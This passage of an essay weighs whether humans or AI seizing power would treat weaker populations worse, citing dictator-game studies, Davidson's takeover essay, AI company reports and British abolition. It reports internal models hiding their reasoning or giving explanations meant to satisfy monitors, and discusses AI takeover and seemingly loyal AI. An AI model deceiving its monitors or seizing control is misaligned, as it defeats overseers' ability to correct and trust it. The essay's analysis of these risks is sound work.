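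By November the gap seemed much wider. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the Axios report, which drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the two companies. Many employees thought the strongest internal models were too dangerous to release, partly because the models hid their reasoning or gave explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. An Anthropic mathematician had used one unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

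Employees disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use only or stop training new ones. Keeping a dangerous model inside the company protects the public from criminals who might misuse it, but also creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise in which outsiders could use the models through business, scientific and mathematical applications without getting their full capabilities. Outsiders would get some of the benefits, but the company would still decide what they could do with the models.

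The November report is weak evidence that a coup is near. Many employees could still use the internal models, and some were worried enough to talk to reporters. A plotter would also need AI that obeys, and these companies were struggling to control theirs. But Davidson and colleagues warn that someone could stage a coup with AI that only seemed loyal, and later lose power to it.

### How people treat those in their power

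Economists have studied unchecked power on a small scale with the "dictator game". One person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. In 2011 the legal scholar Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred studies and found that people gave away about 28 percent of the money on average. About a third gave nothing, and about one in six gave half.

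This generosity depends on the choices available. In experiments that economist John List published in 2007, both players started with $5, and the dictator received another $5. When dictators could only give, about 70 percent gave something. When they could also take the other player's $5, only about 10 percent gave, and many took money instead. But when both players had worked for their money, about two-thirds neither gave nor took anything. Some people therefore seem to respect earned property even if its owner can't defend it, which is mildly encouraging for weaker populations.

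More power can also make people more selfish. In a 2015 study, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let some participants divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with three followers took more at the group's expense than leaders with one, and so did leaders with more options to choose from. People who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but not for long.

The best-known study of power is weaker evidence. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners at Stanford University, and he ended the study after six days because some guards had become abusive. Recordings later showed that the organisers had urged the guards to be tough. In a similar British study by Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam, the guards were reluctant to use their power, and the prisoners overthrew them. The role alone doesn't seem to make people cruel. Instructions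 and group loyalties also matter a great deal.

All these experiments were short and involved little money, and the participants knew that researchers were watching. The participants were also fairly ordinary people, and those who gain power over a whole country may be very different, particularly if they take it by force.

### Who would seize power

Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a person willing to seize the world would probably be worse than a randomly chosen one. People vary greatly in how kind they are, and those who seize power are more likely to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy.

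This selection effect can be large. Suppose 10,000 people have the opportunity to seize power, and 100 of them are ruthless. If half of the ruthless people and 1 percent of the others take the opportunity, 50 ruthless people and 99 others seize power. About a third of those who seize power are then ruthless, compared with 1 percent of those who had the opportunity.

Davidson leans towards thinking that rule by an AI that took over would be less bad than rule by a person who did. Companies train AI systems to be helpful and kind, whereas evolution often rewarded human selfishness. People are also more likely to hurt others out of sadism or revenge. An AI that seized power would also have gone badly wrong, but it might have lost only its willingness to accept human control and kept some of its other good values. Davidson calls the essay a rough research note and admits that future training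 might reward success at tasks much more than kindness.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong. Hubinger agreed with Davidson if it turns out to be easy to give AI good values, but not if it is hard, because an AI that took over would then have much worse values. Hubinger expected newer training methods to make giving AI good values harder. Other commenters pointed out that an AI with strange goals might kill everyone, which hardly any human wants. A population that survives a tyrant may also recover one day.

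Commenters then discussed whether a human ruler would keep other people alive. One argued that once people are fed and housed, most of what they want involves other people. They want to be loved, admired or feared, which is impossible in an empty world. Another replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed the cooperation of those they conquered. This commenter thought a modern Hitler who could replace anyone with a machine might kill nearly everybody, and might find AI companions more amusing than human ones.

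A ruler's wish for human company wouldn't reliably protect the rice farmer, because a few thousand courtiers could satisfy it. Davidson suggests a better reason for hope, which is that people often mistreat others to get ahead, and a secure ruler with enormous wealth would have less need to. But security and wealth wouldn't restrain a ruler who enjoyed cruelty or wanted revenge.

The selection effect also depends on how the group gained its advantage. It is strongest for someone who seized power, and weaker for an elected government that happened to be in office when its country gained the lead. Elections and company promotions may favour ambitious people too, but voters and boards can reject candidates who seem cruel. Even a leader who gains power decently can be succeeded by someone worse.

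### Who could object inside a democracy, a dictatorship or a company

| Holder of the advantage | Who could object | How | What would weaken them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Voters, legislators, judges, journalists, soldiers, officials | Elections, budgets, court rulings, publicity, refusal | Secrecy, emergency powers, loyal machines in official posts |
| Dictator | Generals, security chiefs, party colleagues | Delay, refusal, a coup | Loyal machines in the army and police |
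| Company | Employees, directors, investors, customers, its home government | Resignation, publicity, votes, boycotts, regulation | Automated research, a controlling founder, the absence of rivals |

More people can object in a democracy than under other forms of government, and many of them can do so without risking their lives. After the November report, Representative Greg Casar said Americans should hear directly from the worried employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports. But they were responding to a danger to Americans. Legislators have less reason to speak up for a foreign farmer, who can't vote for them, unless their own voters care.

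A dictator's generals can object more forcefully, because they can remove the dictator. But they usually do so to protect themselves or their country, and the new ruler may treat the weaker population no better. If machines replaced the generals, the ruler's conscience might be the only one that affected how that population was treated.

Employees of AI companies have had some bargaining power because they are hard to replace. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post was viewed more than 115 million times. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had been there for four months and would have needed six to keep any shares in the company. Yet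 two months after his warning, both companies had models so powerful that their own staff feared releasing them.

One reason is competition. Fortune (2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Competition also limits what one company can achieve by refusing. Earlier in the year, the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over safety. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

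A company with a decisive advantage could no longer use competition to excuse its conduct. If it refused a government's order, no other company could carry out the order instead. But its employees would have less power to restrain it, because they would have no comparable company to move to and it might not need them. Its home government could still send police to its offices, unless the company's machines could stop them.

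### Whether moral opposition can restrain a dominant society

Britain's abolition of the slave trade is one of the strongest cases of a powerful society giving up a profitable abuse. In the late eighteenth century, British ships carried tens of thousands of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic each year. A small, mostly Quaker group founded a committee against the trade in London in 1787. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, mostly from people who could not vote, and several hundred thousand people boycotted sugar grown by slaves. Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

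The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost about 1.8 percent of its national income a year for 60 years, including naval patrols and lost business. That is about seven times the share that the main donor countries gave in foreign aid in 2025. About 5,000 British people died in the effort. The navy freed roughly 150,000 people from slave ships.

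Historians have long argued about why Britain turned against slavery. In 1944 Eric Williams argued that it did so because its sugar colonies were declining. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still profitable and growing when Parliament banned it. Drescher's evidence makes pure self-interest an unlikely explanation, but abolitionists did appeal to self-interest to win votes. In 1806 they presented a partial ban as a wartime measure to weaken France and its allies.

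Enslaved people also had leverage. They had overthrown French rule in Haiti by 1804, and in 1831 as many as 60,000 rebelled in Jamaica, which persuaded some British politicians that keeping slavery would be dangerous. In 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. It gave slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's yearly spending, and gave the enslaved people nothing. Most of them had to keep working for their former owners until 1838.

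British abolition is therefore good evidence that moral opposition can make a dominant society bear a heavy burden for people who have no vote in it. But that society may act slowly. British ships carried roughly 700,000 more Africans between the founding of the committee and the ban. It is also less clear that the campaign would have succeeded without slave revolts and wartime politics. People with no means of revolt would have to rely more on the dominant group's kindness and principles, as Hume's account of the powerless implies.

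Abolitionists succeeded partly because slave owners didn't control the state. Planters had money and friends in Parliament, but they couldn't stop it from voting against them or stop the navy from enforcing the law. If a country's automated forces answered to Parliament and the courts, a modern campaign could work similarly. Enforcement might be easier, since machines could patrol without thousands of sailors dying of fever.

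If a few people commanded those forces for themselves, petitions would only work if they changed those people's minds. A boycott would be useless against a group that didn't need customers. The group might include someone like William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament. But Wilberforce needed hundreds of other members to vote with him, and the group could ignore a lone dissenter. A single ruler with a conscience could end an abuse in a day instead of after 20 years of petitions, but a successor could bring it back just as fast.

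The campaign also depended on witnesses. Thomas Clarkson, one of the committee's founders, went to the docks of Bristol and Liverpool to question sailors about the slave ships. Many had seen the captives suffer, and some had suffered badly themselves. An automated mine or prison camp would have no crew to question, and its owners could keep any recordings to themselves.
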